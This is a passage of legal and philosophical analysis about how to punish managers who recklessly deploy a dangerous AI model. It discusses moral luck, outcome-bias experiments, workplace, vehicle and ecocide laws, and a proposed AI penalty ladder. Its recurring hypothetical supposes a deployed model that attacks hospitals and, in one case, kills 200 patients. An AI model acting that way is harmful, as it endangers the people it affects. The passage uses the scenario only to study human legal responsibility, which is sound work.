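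## Moral luck: should the same risk be punished more when it ends badly?

Even if a clear offence covered the managers in both case 3 and case 4, a legislature would still have to decide whether they should get the same sentence. They deployed the same model with the same knowledge, but in case 4 it killed 200 people. Most people and most legal systems would punish the managers in case 4 more, though philosophers have found it hard to explain why.

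Philosophers call this problem "moral luck", a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in a pair of papers in 1976. A person has moral luck if we rightly judge her partly on something she could not control. Nagel's *Moral Luck* describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a small lapse to regret, although he was just as negligent.

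Nagel does not think we judge people more harshly after a bad outcome just because the news shocks us, since we can predict the judgment before we know the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not.

Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), he called the driver's feeling "agent-regret", which differs from a bystander's sadness. An engineer who tested a model carefully and then saw it kill people might feel the same. Agent-regret is no reason to punish her, but it is easy to confuse with guilt.

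### The argument for equal punishment

The argument against counting results has five steps. Assume that the attack in case 4 was over before anyone could stop it.

1. People deserve blame only for what is under their control.
2. The managers controlled the decision to deploy the model, and they made it in the same way in both cases. They did not control whether the model then attacked.
3. The managers in cases 3 and 4 are therefore equally to blame.
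4. Punishment should be proportional to blame.
5. The managers therefore deserve the same punishment.

In *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw* (1994), the law professor Sanford Kadish illustrates moral luck with the case of a man who stabbed his son and pleaded guilty. The man served several months of a two-year sentence and was released on parole. Three months later the son died of his injuries, and the prosecutor charged the father with murder. Kadish argues that the father had done nothing in the meantime to deserve more punishment. He had not become more dangerous either, so the public did not need more protection from him.

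Kadish also imagines a law that halves the punishment for crimes committed under a half-moon. Neither public safety nor justice could support such a law, and he thinks the same is true of punishing an attacker less because his victim happened to have a good surgeon.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts*, would rewrite the law of homicide so that a conviction does not require a death. He compares two gunmen with the same motives and plan. One kills his enemy, and the other misses because a mosquito lands on his nose. Feinberg would convict both of a new crime, "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior". It would also cover people who culpably create an unreasonable risk of killing someone, even if they do not notice the risk. The managers in cases 3 and 4 would then be guilty of the same crime, although a judge could still distinguish between offenders by their motives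 or how careless they were.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, the theorists who judge risk by the defendant's own estimate, define the essence of culpability as "insufficient concern", a phrase Sarch quotes from their book. Under this definition, results cannot affect culpability. The managers showed the same lack of concern for hospital patients in both cases, and the later deaths could not increase it.

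### Luck before the decision

Nagel worries mainly that the first step would excuse almost everyone. Someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. Similarly, a manager at a rival company might be as reckless as the managers in case 3, but she never had to choose because her model never became able to attack hospitals. If luck cannot affect blame, she seems as blameworthy as they are. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts this kind of conclusion, but few legislators would.

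Kadish answers that luck before a choice is different from luck after it. The managers in case 3 may have been unlucky to face the decision, but they still made it, and we blame them for making it. Robert Hartman, who believes in moral luck, doubts that this distinction is sound. He imagines three would-be murderers. One sneezes before she can pull the trigger, another fires but hits a passing bird, and the third kills her target. He argues that if the sneeze makes the first less blameworthy than the second, then the bird should make the second less blameworthy than the third.

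One reply is that all three are equally to blame. Criminal courts have another reason to draw the line where Kadish does. They can prove that managers decided to deploy a model, but they can only guess what the rival would have done.

### The case for counting the deaths

Michael Moore, a leading defender of punishing results, argues that the best explanation for the fact that people feel guiltier when their recklessness kills someone than when it does not is that they are guiltier. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, agrees that results matter morally but finds this argument circular. Greater feelings of guilt show greater guilt only if the feelings are appropriate, which is the point in dispute. Gardner adds that feelings can be mistaken. Because of his upbringing, he might feel uneasy on seeing two men kiss without believing that they are doing anything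 wrong.

Moore has a better argument, based on the ordinary meaning of "luck". If a freak wind blows a bullet off course, the gunman fails because of luck. But if the bullet flies straight and kills, nobody would normally call the killer unlucky, even though he did not control the wind. On this view, the managers in case 4 cannot call the deaths bad luck, since their own tests had shown that the model could disable hospitals. The argument works well if an attack was likely, but an attack with a one in 10,000 chance looks more like the freak wind.

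Michael Otsuka compares recklessness to a bet. A careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road is not to blame, because he could not have avoided it by driving better. A reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving carefully, so by choosing to gamble he accepts that he may be more to blame if the gamble goes wrong. This argument applies to the managers, who could have waited for the safeguards. But it does not explain why a bad outcome should make them more to blame for taking the risk, instead of just making them responsible for more harm.

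The families of the dead in case 4 also have a claim on the law. Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, compares two gunmen and notes that the one who hits his victim violates a right not to be harmed as well as a right not to be endangered, while the one who misses violates only the second. The 200 patients in case 4 therefore suffered a wrong that nobody suffered in case 3. Feinberg would leave compensation to civil law, and he suspects that talk of criminals "paying" for harm confuses the two systems. But families may also want a court to establish who was responsible for the deaths, and a conviction for risk-taking alone would not do that.

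A court could meet this claim without imposing a longer sentence by using Zimmerman's distinction between the scope of blame (what someone is to blame for) and its degree (how much she is to blame). The managers in case 4 are responsible for 200 deaths as well as for a reckless deployment, but they are no more blameworthy than the managers in case 3. The court could therefore name the deaths in its verdict and still impose the same sentence as in case 3.

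### Lewis's penal lottery

The philosopher David Lewis offered a defence of present practice in 1989, although he doubted it himself. Suppose Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and care, and Dee kills his enemy while Dum misses. Suppose also that the law punished both by lottery, with the odds set by the risk they imposed. If each victim faced an 80% risk of death, each gunman would draw from ten straws, eight of them short. A short straw would mean the heaviest penalty, such as execution, and a long straw would mean a brief prison sentence. Both men would face the same odds, so in one sense they would receive the same punishment.

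Lewis then changes the lottery one step at a time. An official could draw the straws before the trial. The official could instead re-enact the crime, and the criminal would lose if the stand-in victim died. Finally, the original crime could serve as its own re-enactment. Dee, whose victim died, would then lose and Dum, whose victim lived, would win, which is how courts already sentence them. Lewis sees no important difference in justice between any two steps, so he concludes that present practice is exactly as fair as drawing straws.

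The last version has an advantage for AI cases because nobody has to calculate the risk. Two experts may disagree by a factor of 50 about the chance that a model would attack, but the managers' chance of a heavy sentence was the same as that chance, whatever it was. However, Lewis's lottery also punishes the winners, so that everyone takes the trial seriously. Where no offence covers case 3, the winners do not even go to trial.

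We often count a lottery as equal treatment when we have to hand out a burden we cannot divide, but this lottery gives two equally guilty people very different punishments. Lewis thought the lottery's defenders were winning the argument but that justice was somehow on the other side. Kadish is more confident that the lottery is unjust. A child whose parent spanks him twice and his sister once for the same offence would rightly feel wronged, even if the parent had left the number to chance. Anyone who wants a heavier sentence in case 4 must therefore either accept sentencing by lottery or show, as Moore tries to, that the deaths make the managers deserve more punishment.

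### Experiments on outcomes and blame

In 2009 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and three colleagues used a game to test the effect of outcomes. One player divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually produced a selfish split, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player could then add to or reduce the first player's money. This response depended on the choice of die, but also, to a substantial extent, on the accidental result of the roll.

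People seem to care less about outcomes when they compare cases side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, who showed participants two stories that differed only in how they ended. Participants tended to blame the two characters equally. When each participant read just one story, those who read the more harmful version blamed the character more, almost entirely because they also judged the character to be more negligent. Kneer and Machery also found that outcomes affected opinions about punishment more than opinions about blame.

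Jurors see only one case, like the participants who read one story. A jury in case 4 would know about the 200 deaths and might find the managers' test results more alarming than a jury in case 3 would, although the results are identical. A judge could reduce this effect by asking jurors what they would think of the decision if nobody had died. But experiments with short stories and $10 games may not reliably predict how a jury would judge after hearing weeks of evidence.

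The findings weaken Moore's case because they suggest that our harsher reaction to bad outcomes comes partly from misjudging how careless the person was, but they do not show that the whole reaction is a mistake.

### Sentencing cases 3 and 4

| View | Are the managers in case 4 more to blame? | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decision counts | No | The same |
| Results increase what people deserve | Yes | Longer in case 4 |
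| Results affect scope but not degree | No, but they are to blame for the deaths too | The same, with a different verdict |
| Penal lottery | No | Longer in case 4, because they lost |

Feinberg's argument requires only that murderers and attempted murderers get equal sentences, so legislators who accept it must still decide how long those sentences should be. He takes the example of a country that gives murderers 40 years and attempted murderers ten. It could give both 40, both ten, or something in between, such as 25.

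Suppose the law gives 20 years in case 4 and two in case 3. Raising the sentence in case 3 to match would mean 20 years for managers whose model never hurt anyone, after a trial in which experts disagreed about whether it was dangerous. A wrongful conviction would be a disaster for the defendant. Henning Jensen objects more generally that everyone takes some risks, and that full blame for all of them would make normal life impossible. An offence limited to deploying models above a statutory danger threshold would largely avoid Jensen's objection, but proving that a model was that dangerous would still be difficult.

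Lowering the higher figure would mean a two-year sentence for causing 200 deaths. The families and most of the public would be outraged. Kadish thinks their intuition is irrational but still advises reformers to be cautious, because a law that openly defies deeply held moral beliefs may lose public acceptance. Feinberg accepts that public opinion can be a reason to keep a law, but not that it shows the law is right.

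Legislators could narrow the gap without settling the dispute. Even if Moore is right that the managers in case 4 deserve more punishment, his argument does not show that they deserve ten times as much. The gap can be widest when the harm is unintended. Katz asks in *Harm and Justification in Negligence* why criminal law separates harmful from harmless conduct more sharply when the wrongdoer was negligent than when he acted intentionally. Under the Model Penal Code, negligently causing a death is a felony, while recklessly endangering someone is a misdemeanour. Managers who never noticed a danger that killed one patient could therefore be guilty of a more serious crime than the managers in case 3, who knew that their model could disable hospitals. Many statutes avoid this result by punishing the dangerous conduct and adding to the penalty if someone dies.

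### A small chance of killing millions

Most examples in this debate involve a single victim. Suppose instead that a manager knowingly deploys a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, as in Weil's example.

Nagel suggests that we seem to blame people for negligence and failed attempts in proportion to their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. If the million people die, and the manager's fault is the same as in case 4, she would be 5,000 times as much to blame as the managers there, which no sentence could reflect. If nobody dies, the formula gives her no blame, although Nagel thinks a drunk driver who hits no one still deserves some. The formula is therefore no use for sentencing this manager, though it may fairly describe how we judge road accidents.

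Under the penal lottery, the manager would have a one in 10,000 chance of a heavy sentence, which matches the risk to each potential victim. But someone who exposed only one person to that risk would face the same lottery, because Lewis designed it for a gunman with one target. The lottery also assumes that a court will still exist to punish those who lose.

A view that judges only the decision extends more easily, since the manager has made the same decision whether or not anyone dies. But it still needs a way to measure how bad the decision was. The expected number of deaths is 100, but she does not seem as wicked as someone who knowingly kills 100 people, because she thinks it very unlikely that anyone will die. If we look only at the risk to each person, the decision seems almost ordinary, since one in 10,000 is close to an average American's chance of dying in a road crash in a year.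 Feinberg's phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves a jury to choose between these measures.

Moore's view has a stranger consequence. If most of what people deserve depends on results, a hundred companies could each take this gamble and probably nobody in the industry would deserve severe punishment. Believers in moral luck do not have to accept this. Nagel himself allows that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". If the manager's system cured a disease instead of killing anyone, the cure would not justify her gamble, and a court could still punish her severely for taking it.

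## Heavier penalties when someone dies: workplace and vehicle law

Safety statutes differ widely in how much a death adds to the penalty for a breach. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Queensland's Work Health and Safety Act and the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whose offences are not yet in force, set these maximum prison terms:

| Conduct | Nobody hurt | Someone dies |
|---|---|---|
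| US: wilfully breaking a workplace safety standard | Not a crime | 6 months |
| Queensland: recklessly exposing someone to a risk of death | 5 years | 20 years (for a separate crime, industrial manslaughter) |
| UK: giving officials false safety information about self-driving cars | 5 years | 14 years |

### The American law that waits for a death

Allen Elias, the fertiliser company owner who sent workers into a tank containing cyanide, received 17 years in prison, mostly because environmental law covered what he did. Under the main workplace safety statute he could not have faced a charge for the danger itself, because Scott Dominguez survived. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Willful Violation Of A Safety Standard Which Causes Death To An Employee*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, the workplace offence has four elements:

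1. The defendant is an employer whose business affects commerce.
2. The employer broke a federal safety standard, rule or regulation.
3. The breach was wilful.
4. The breach caused an employee's death.

The second element covers only breaches of specific standards, rules, orders and regulations. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and the U.S. Code lets officials fine them for wilfully breaching it, but the criminal provision does not cover that duty. An employer who knowingly ignores a hazard that no standard addresses therefore does not commit this crime, even if a worker dies. An AI law on the same pattern would cover very little until officials had written detailed standards. The fourth element would also have to change, because the 200 patients in case 4 did not work for the developer.

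A first offence carries up to six months in prison and a $10,000 fine, and a second conviction doubles both limits, according to the text on OpenJurist. The lawyers Schwartz and Conn point out that a 1984 sentencing law raised the maximum fines to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company, but the prison term is still that of a minor misdemeanour. Knowingly falsifying a required safety record also carries up to six months, even if nobody dies, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 29, §666*.

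Federal prosecutors rarely use the death offence. Trade unions estimate that there were roughly 100 prosecutions in the Act's first 50 years, when some 400,000 Americans died at work. Most of those deaths probably did not involve a wilful breach, so comparing the two figures overstates how much prosecutors have neglected the offence. Still, they have little reason to spend years proving wilfulness and causation for a six-month sentence.

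Democrats in Congress have repeatedly introduced the Protecting America's Workers Act, which would raise the maximum sentence for a death to ten years and create an offence for serious injuries carrying up to five years. It would also replace "wilful" with "knowing" and make responsible officers liable. Congress has never passed it. In 2015 the Justice Department instead encouraged prosecutors to look for environmental crimes and other felonies in workplace cases, as they had done in the Elias case. Even the reform bill would still require an injury or death, so an AI version of it would not cover case 3.

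### Australia's four levels

Australian legislators deliberately took the opposite approach. In 2011 Australia's governments agreed on a model work health and safety law, which every jurisdiction except Victoria has since adopted with local changes. A business must do what is reasonably practicable to protect its workers and anyone else its work puts at risk. Breaching that duty is a crime, and the seriousness of the offence depends on the danger and the defendant's fault. The table gives maximum company fines from Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026), with offences as the model law defines them. The Commonwealth column shows fines under the federal version, which covers federal agencies and some national companies.

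| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Commonwealth | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 | A breach of the duty | A$827,000 | A$500,000 |
| Category 2 | A breach that exposed someone to a risk of death or serious harm | A$2.5 million | A$1.5 million |
| Category 1 (section 31) | The same exposure, with recklessness or gross negligence | A$17 million | A$3 million |
| Industrial manslaughter | A breach that caused a death, with recklessness or gross negligence | A$18 million | A$10 million |

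Under Commonwealth law, recklessness multiplies the maximum fine by almost seven, and a death then adds about 6%. In Queensland, recklessness doubles the maximum fine, and a death then more than triples it. In South Australia and Tasmania, a death multiplies it by six. A death also raises the maximum prison term, from 15 years to 25 under Commonwealth law and from five to 20 in Queensland. Western Australia has departed further from the model law, because its Category 1 offence requires an actual death or serious injury.

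Individuals can commit these offences too. An officer, such as a director or chief executive, must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its duty. That includes understanding the hazards, providing enough resources to control them and checking that safety procedures work. The old wording of section 31 referred to exposing a person "to whom the duty is owed", which left doubt about whether it covered officers, because their duty concerns the company's compliance. A draft amendment by the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee (2023) removed that doubt by covering officers who expose someone the company has a duty to protect. An AI law that puts a safety duty on developers would need similar wording to reach their executives.

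### Why Australia added a crime for deaths

The model law originally had no manslaughter offence. A 2008 government review had argued that penalties should depend on culpability. It warned that the "natural abhorrence" people feel towards deaths at work would distort the law, and that terrible safety failures might escape serious punishment if they happened not to kill anyone.

Ten years later, Safe Work Australia's *Review of the model WHS laws* found that prosecutors had won very few Category 1 cases, perhaps because recklessness was hard to prove. It recommended adding gross negligence to section 31 as an alternative to recklessness and creating a separate crime of industrial manslaughter.

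Business groups objected that a death offence would undermine a system designed to prevent harm, and that ordinary manslaughter law was enough. The review disagreed that manslaughter law was enough, because prosecutors had to find one grossly negligent person who embodied the company, which is easy with a small family firm and almost impossible with a large corporation. It recommended letting courts add together the failings of several employees. Its other main reason for supporting a new offence was public demand for a crime that recognised the death. According to Fair Work Mate's *Industrial Manslaughter Laws & Penalties by State (2026)* (2026), all nine Australian jurisdictions now have such an offence.

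Slabe, who proposed the offence of failing to prevent AI harm, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. His AI proposal requires harm above a threshold, so it copies only the top level of the Australian system. Section 31 would be a better model for anyone who wants to punish the managers in case 3.

### Who has been punished

The explosives company Orica pleaded guilty under section 31 in New South Wales and was fined A$1.2 million in 2024. According to SafeWork NSW (2024), two workers had breathed cobalt dust for years, and one developed asthma. OHS Reps' *$1.2M FINE FOR RECKLESSNESS IN FILTHY WORKPLACE* reports that the company knew the ventilation was defective and did not act on repeated air and biological tests. An AI developer that kept deploying a model after alarming evaluation results would be acting similarly, and those results would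 make recklessness easier to prove.

Michael Walsh, a Queensland building contractor, went to jail under the same section after a worker was impaled on an uncapped steel bar. He had been warned about the bar and the deep trench it stood in, but InQld's *Boss jailed after worker impaled on bar at construction site* (2022) reports that he took no action.

Prosecutors have also used section 31 after deaths. In 2023 a New South Wales court fined a tree-cutting company A$2.025 million after a woodchipper killed an employee, according to *Prosecutions 2022* by the safety consultancy Action OHS. The state had no industrial manslaughter offence at the time.

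Queensland's first industrial manslaughter conviction was of Brisbane Auto Recycling, where a reversing forklift killed a worker. The company pleaded guilty and was fined A$3 million. Its two directors pleaded guilty to reckless conduct instead and received suspended prison sentences. People at the company misled the emergency services and the dead man's family, according to the legal website Go To Court. Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small repair business, became the first individual jailed for industrial manslaughter in Queensland, after a friend died helping him unload a truck. He had to serve 18 months, then a record under Australian workplace safety law, according to OHS Reps' *Prosecutions*.

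In Victoria, the director of a stonemasonry company drove a forklift down a slope with a high, swinging load. The forklift tipped over and crushed a worker. The company was fined A$1.3 million, which appeal judges thought manifestly inadequate and raised to A$3 million (Action OHS's *Prosecutions 2025*).

These manslaughter convictions all involved small businesses whose owners worked close to the danger. A larger company can face a less serious charge than its worker. After a crane accident in Canberra, the driver pleaded guilty to a Category 1 offence, the more serious charge, and received a suspended 12-month sentence, while the construction company Multiplex pleaded guilty to a Category 2 offence and was fined A$150,000, according to WorkSafe ACT's *List of Prosecutions*. A frontier developer is much more like Multiplex than Owen's repair shop. The engineer directly involved might face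 the most serious charge unless the law gave executives clear duties of their own.

### How often prosecutors use section 31 when nobody is hurt

Category 1 prosecutions where no one was harmed are probably very rare, though there seems to be no reliable count. Judging by past practice, the 2018 review expected Category 1 prosecutions without a death to be rare. Orica and Walsh show that injuries can be enough, but the charges still followed harm. South Australia's first Category 1 conviction for recklessness of any kind came only in November 2024, according to Mondaq's *Record fine in South Australia for reckless conduct offence in the workplace*.

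Figures for all workplace safety offences show a similar pattern. Fair Work Mate's *Workplace Safety Prosecutions in Australia* counts 1,370 prosecutions from 2020 to 2024, of which 17% followed a death and 52% a serious injury. The remaining 31% must include some minor injuries as well as cases without injury. The underlying database records only successful prosecutions and lists each defendant separately. Safe Work Australia's *Prosecutions data dictionary* (2025) warns against using it to count deaths and injuries.

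When prosecutors act before anyone is injured, they often choose a lesser charge. A Queensland asbestos case with no recorded injury ended in an A$8,000 fine for Category 3 offences (Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor's *Individual fined $8000 asbestos breach*). In New South Wales, an inspector saw a builder's worker at risk of falling, and two years later a court fined the company A$1,000 for breaking a safety regulation. Court procedure may encourage this choice. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* explains that a Category 1 case against an individual must go through the full procedure for serious crimes, while judges can usually try lesser charges without a jury.

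*The rise on the use of 'pure risk' WHS prosecutions* (Johnstone, 2024) reports that prosecutions where no accident has occurred are becoming more common in some states. Johnstone identifies two practical problems that an AI regulator would share. The first is detecting the danger. Companies generally have no duty to report a danger that has not yet led to an incident, so inspectors depend on visits, complaints and occasional self-reports. An ambulance service in New South Wales was prosecuted after reporting its own poor control of restricted drugs, which may discourage others from reporting themselves.

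The second problem is proving what the company should have done. Prosecutors can point to regulations, industry codes and expert guidance, but frontier AI has few such codes. In one case, prosecutors relied on the improvements a waste company made after inspectors ordered it to act. Similarly, if a regulator ordered OpenAI to isolate its test computers properly, prosecutors could use the new barriers as evidence that proper isolation had been practicable all along.

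Johnstone also describes an English case that could make danger much easier to prove. In 1993, the Court of Appeal considered a prosecution of the Science Museum in London, whose cooling tower contained the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease. The judges rejected the museum's argument that prosecutors had to show an actual danger to the public, and decided that a possibility of danger was enough. Prosecutors had to show that the bacterium was in the system and might escape, but not that anyone outside could have breathed it in. Australian courts have adopted this reasoning. England may have no general crime of reckless endangerment, but an employer there can commit an offence by exposing the public to a risk through its work.

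In case 3, prosecutors might compare the model's ability to disable hospitals with the bacterium in the tower. They would not have to predict an attack, so the managers' reply that their results showed ability and not inclination would be weaker. But almost every capable model could possibly do serious harm, so a test this loose cannot distinguish reckless developers from careful ones. In the museum's case, that distinction depended on precautions, and the museum's owners had not cleaned and treated the water properly. An AI trial would likewise be mainly about the missing safeguards. Section 31 might apply directly if a developer did this work in Australia, because its duty extends to people outside the company, but that argument is untested.

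### Lying about a self-driving car

The Automated Vehicles Act requires companies that want to put self-driving cars on British roads to give the government information about their safety. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it withholds required safety information, or if it provides false or misleading information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely its vehicles are likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew about the falsehood or omission, but the company has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters required information is guilty only if they intended to keep accurate information from the government.

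The maximum is five years in prison, the same as for the American false statements offence used after Davis-Besse. It rises to 14 years if someone is killed or seriously injured. For that aggravated offence, the prosecution has to prove four things:

1. The company or person committed one of the section 24 offences.
2. Accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident.
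3. A vehicle using the same self-driving feature was involved in an incident of that kind.
4. Someone was killed or seriously injured as a result.

Suppose a company's tests show that its cars often fail to detect cyclists without lights, and the company leaves this out of a required report. If one of the cars then hits and kills an unlit cyclist at night, the company could be guilty of the aggravated offence. It could not be guilty if the car killed the cyclist because its brakes failed, since the omitted results had nothing to do with brakes.

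This link is much looser than the one in manslaughter law. Prosecutors do not have to prove that officials would have read the report and kept the cars off the road, or that the cyclist would then have lived. Under the reasoning in *Broughton*, such doubts could defeat a manslaughter charge based on an omission. Under the Act, the defendant can escape the aggravated offence by proving that the original breach no longer had a significant effect on the risk when the crash happened. For example, a company might show that it had corrected its report and that officials had approved a fix.

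The offence's weakness is that it covers only information a company should have provided. A company that never tested its cars at night may have nothing to withhold, unless officials had required those results. An AI version would therefore need to require specific tests as well as honest reporting.

The Act also makes senior managers and nominated individuals liable in some circumstances. A minister quoted by TaxiPoint describes the result as a duty of candour. Nobody knows how well it will work, because the UK government does not plan to finish the necessary regulations until the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

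### A penalty ladder for AI

A legislature could combine the Australian and British approaches by creating three AI offences of increasing seriousness, each with a higher maximum penalty if people die. Companies would also face fines linked to their revenue. The prison terms below are illustrative.

| Offence | Fault | Nobody hurt | People die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model without a required test | Knew, or should have known, that nobody had run the test | 1 year | 3 years |
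| Deploying a model while withholding evidence of serious danger from the regulator | Knew of the evidence | 5 years | 10 years |
| Deploying a model that could cause mass death or disable essential services, without adequate safeguards | Recklessness about that danger | 10 years | 15 years |

For the first two offences, the higher maximum would apply only if the deaths were of the kind the test or evidence concerned, as in the British Act. For the third, it would apply only if the deployment contributed substantially to the deaths, as in Australian industrial manslaughter law.

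An offence that harms no one always carries a maximum sentence at least as long as the maximum for the offence above it in the table when that offence causes a death. A manager who carelessly overlooked a test could therefore never face a longer sentence than one who knowingly hid a danger, even if only the first manager's conduct killed someone. American law breaks this rule when it treats negligent homicide as more serious than reckless endangerment.

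| | Offence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | No required test | 1 year |
| Case 2 | Withholding the engineers' memo | 5 years, or 10 if the managers were reckless about a danger to life or essential services |
| Case 3 | Reckless deployment | 10 years |
| Case 4 | Reckless deployment causing death | 15 years |

The developer in case 1 would probably receive a fine, since its model was safe. Case 2 depends on a duty to report evidence like the memo. In case 4, 15 years may seem short for 200 deaths. Prosecutors in England could still charge manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but the ladder would give them a charge they could prove if the manslaughter case failed. If the untested model in case 1 instead helped a terrorist kill people with a biological weapon, the managers could face three years in prison even though *Rose* might rule out manslaughter.

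### What the gap does to deterrence

Suppose a manager thinks deployment has a 1% chance of killing people. She puts her chance of conviction at 5% if nobody is hurt and 80% if people die, and she assumes a court would impose the maximum sentence. The table shows her expected sentence under three laws.

| Maximum if nobody is hurt / if people die | Expected from a safe outcome | Expected from deaths | Total |
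|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 20 years | 0 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |
| 2 / 20 years | 0.10 years | 0.16 years | 0.26 years |
| 10 / 15 years | 0.50 years | 0.12 years | 0.62 years |

The ladder's penalties of 10 years for a harmless deployment and 15 years if people die deter her more than twice as strongly as penalties of 2 and 20 years, even though the sentence for killing people is shorter. Because she is nearly certain that nobody will die, adding one year to the penalty for a harmless deployment deters her more than adding five years to the penalty for deaths.

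That result depends on prosecutors using the lesser offence. If the chance of conviction when no harm occurs fell below about 0.8%, an extra year on the penalty for deaths would deter her more. Australia's record suggests this is a real danger, so spending on inspectors might do more than a longer sentence.

Legislators still have a good reason to keep some gap. Once the managers in case 3 have deployed the model, they have already committed the offence, and they might otherwise keep it running to avoid drawing attention to their crime. An extra five years for deaths gives them more reason to shut it down before it attacks a hospital. Legislators could strengthen this incentive by reducing the sentence for managers who withdraw a model and report the danger promptly. The British defence similarly spares a company the aggravated offence if it repairs the effects of its lie in time.

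### What the gap does to charging

A wide gap between the penalties for the greater and lesser offences gives prosecutors more power in plea negotiations. A manager who faces 20 years if convicted at trial, but two if she admits the lesser offence, may plead guilty even if she has a good defence. If the penalties were 15 and ten years, she would have more reason to go to trial.

Where the gap is narrow, as in Australia's Commonwealth law, a prosecutor who is unsure of proving that a company caused a death can instead charge Category 1, which has a maximum fine only 6% lower. That would be useful in AI cases, where a user's choices or incomplete logs may leave causation in doubt. But the families would then get a conviction that did not cover the deaths. Avoiding that outcome was one reason Australians wanted an industrial manslaughter offence.

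Time limits for prosecution can matter as much as penalties. According to the law firm Maddocks, prosecutors in at least one Australian jurisdiction can bring an industrial manslaughter charge at any time. Category 1 charges have a deadline, but a court can extend it if evidence emerges that prosecutors could not reasonably have found earlier. The same extension would help with AI dangers that stay hidden for years.

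## Ecocide and the idea of an international crime of catastrophic risk

A national penalty ladder does not cover a dangerous model whose developer is in a country without one. International criminal law could in principle fill that gap. Environmental campaigners have drafted an international crime, ecocide, that punishes people for creating a danger. They want to add it to the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Court can currently try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

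### The 2021 definition

In late 2020 a campaign group asked twelve lawyers from around the world to define the crime. Under the text they agreed on, published in Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), prosecutors would have to prove three things:

1. The defendant's act or omission was "unlawful or wanton".
2. It created a substantial likelihood of severe environmental damage that would also be widespread or long-term.
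3. The defendant knew of that likelihood.

Suppose a mining company stores toxic waste behind a dam, and its engineers report that the dam will probably fail. Executives who keep filling it could commit ecocide even if the dam holds. The panel describes ecocide as "a crime of endangerment rather than of material result".

"Unlawful" includes breaches of national law, because international environmental law contains few outright bans. A lawful act is "wanton" if the defendant recklessly disregards damage that would clearly outweigh the expected social and economic benefits. The panel added this test because even useful projects, such as housing and transport links, can do severe damage.

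| Damage | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Severe | Very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on important resources |
| Widespread | Reaching beyond a limited area, crossing a border, or affecting a whole ecosystem, a whole species or many people |
| Long-term | Irreversible, or too great for nature to repair within a reasonable time |

The panel deliberately set no minimum area. Under guidance on an earlier treaty, "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres, which could exclude a disaster that harmed thousands of people in one city. Prosecutors also would not have to wait to see whether nature recovered.

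A lawful act can be wanton, so following every rule would not protect a company that took a terrible risk, though it might under the American waste law on knowing endangerment.

The panel's best precedent is the Rome Statute's war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will do excessive damage to the environment. The damage does not have to occur. The panel also cites genocide, because prosecutors need not show that anyone destroyed the group. That comparison is weaker, since genocide nearly always has victims. Opinio Juris' *A Tale of Two Definitions* (2023) lists the endangerment approach among four parts of the definition that need strengthening.

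### Progress at the ICC and in national law

*Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and that the Democratic Republic of the Congo later supported them. The three states submitted the panel's definition, according to Stop Ecocide International's *For governments and diplomats*. Two-thirds of the Court's members would have to agree (Erian, 2021, *Can international criminal law protect the environment?*), which means about 80 of roughly 120 countries. Just Security's *Why Criminalize Ecocide?* calls amending the treaty "a Herculean task". The amendment was still a proposal in November 2026.

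Regional and national legislators have moved faster, but most of them have made the gravest offence depend on actual damage.

| Law or proposal | Does the damage have to occur? |
|---|---|
| Proposed ICC amendment | No |
| EU Environmental Crime Directive (2024), aggravated offence | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention (2025), "particularly serious offence" | Yes |
| Belgian penal code | Yes |
| Ukrainian criminal code | Not always |

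The EU directive requires member states to create an aggravated offence for crimes that destroy an important ecosystem or do widespread, lasting damage to air, soil or water. The maximum sentence must be at least eight years. Many of the directive's ordinary offences cover conduct that is likely to cause damage, even if none occurs, so its structure resembles the safety laws that increase the penalty when someone dies. The Council of Europe's convention, which binds only countries that ratify it, has a similar aggravated offence.

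Belgium's ecocide law took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The damage must be severe, widespread and long-term, and the defendant must have known that the act would cause it. Ukraine's much older offence is closer to the panel's idea because it also covers acts that may cause an environmental disaster. Mauritius introduced a crime of ecocide in April 2026 with a maximum sentence of ten years, and Croatia's government sent a proposal to parliament in September.

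### Heller's objections

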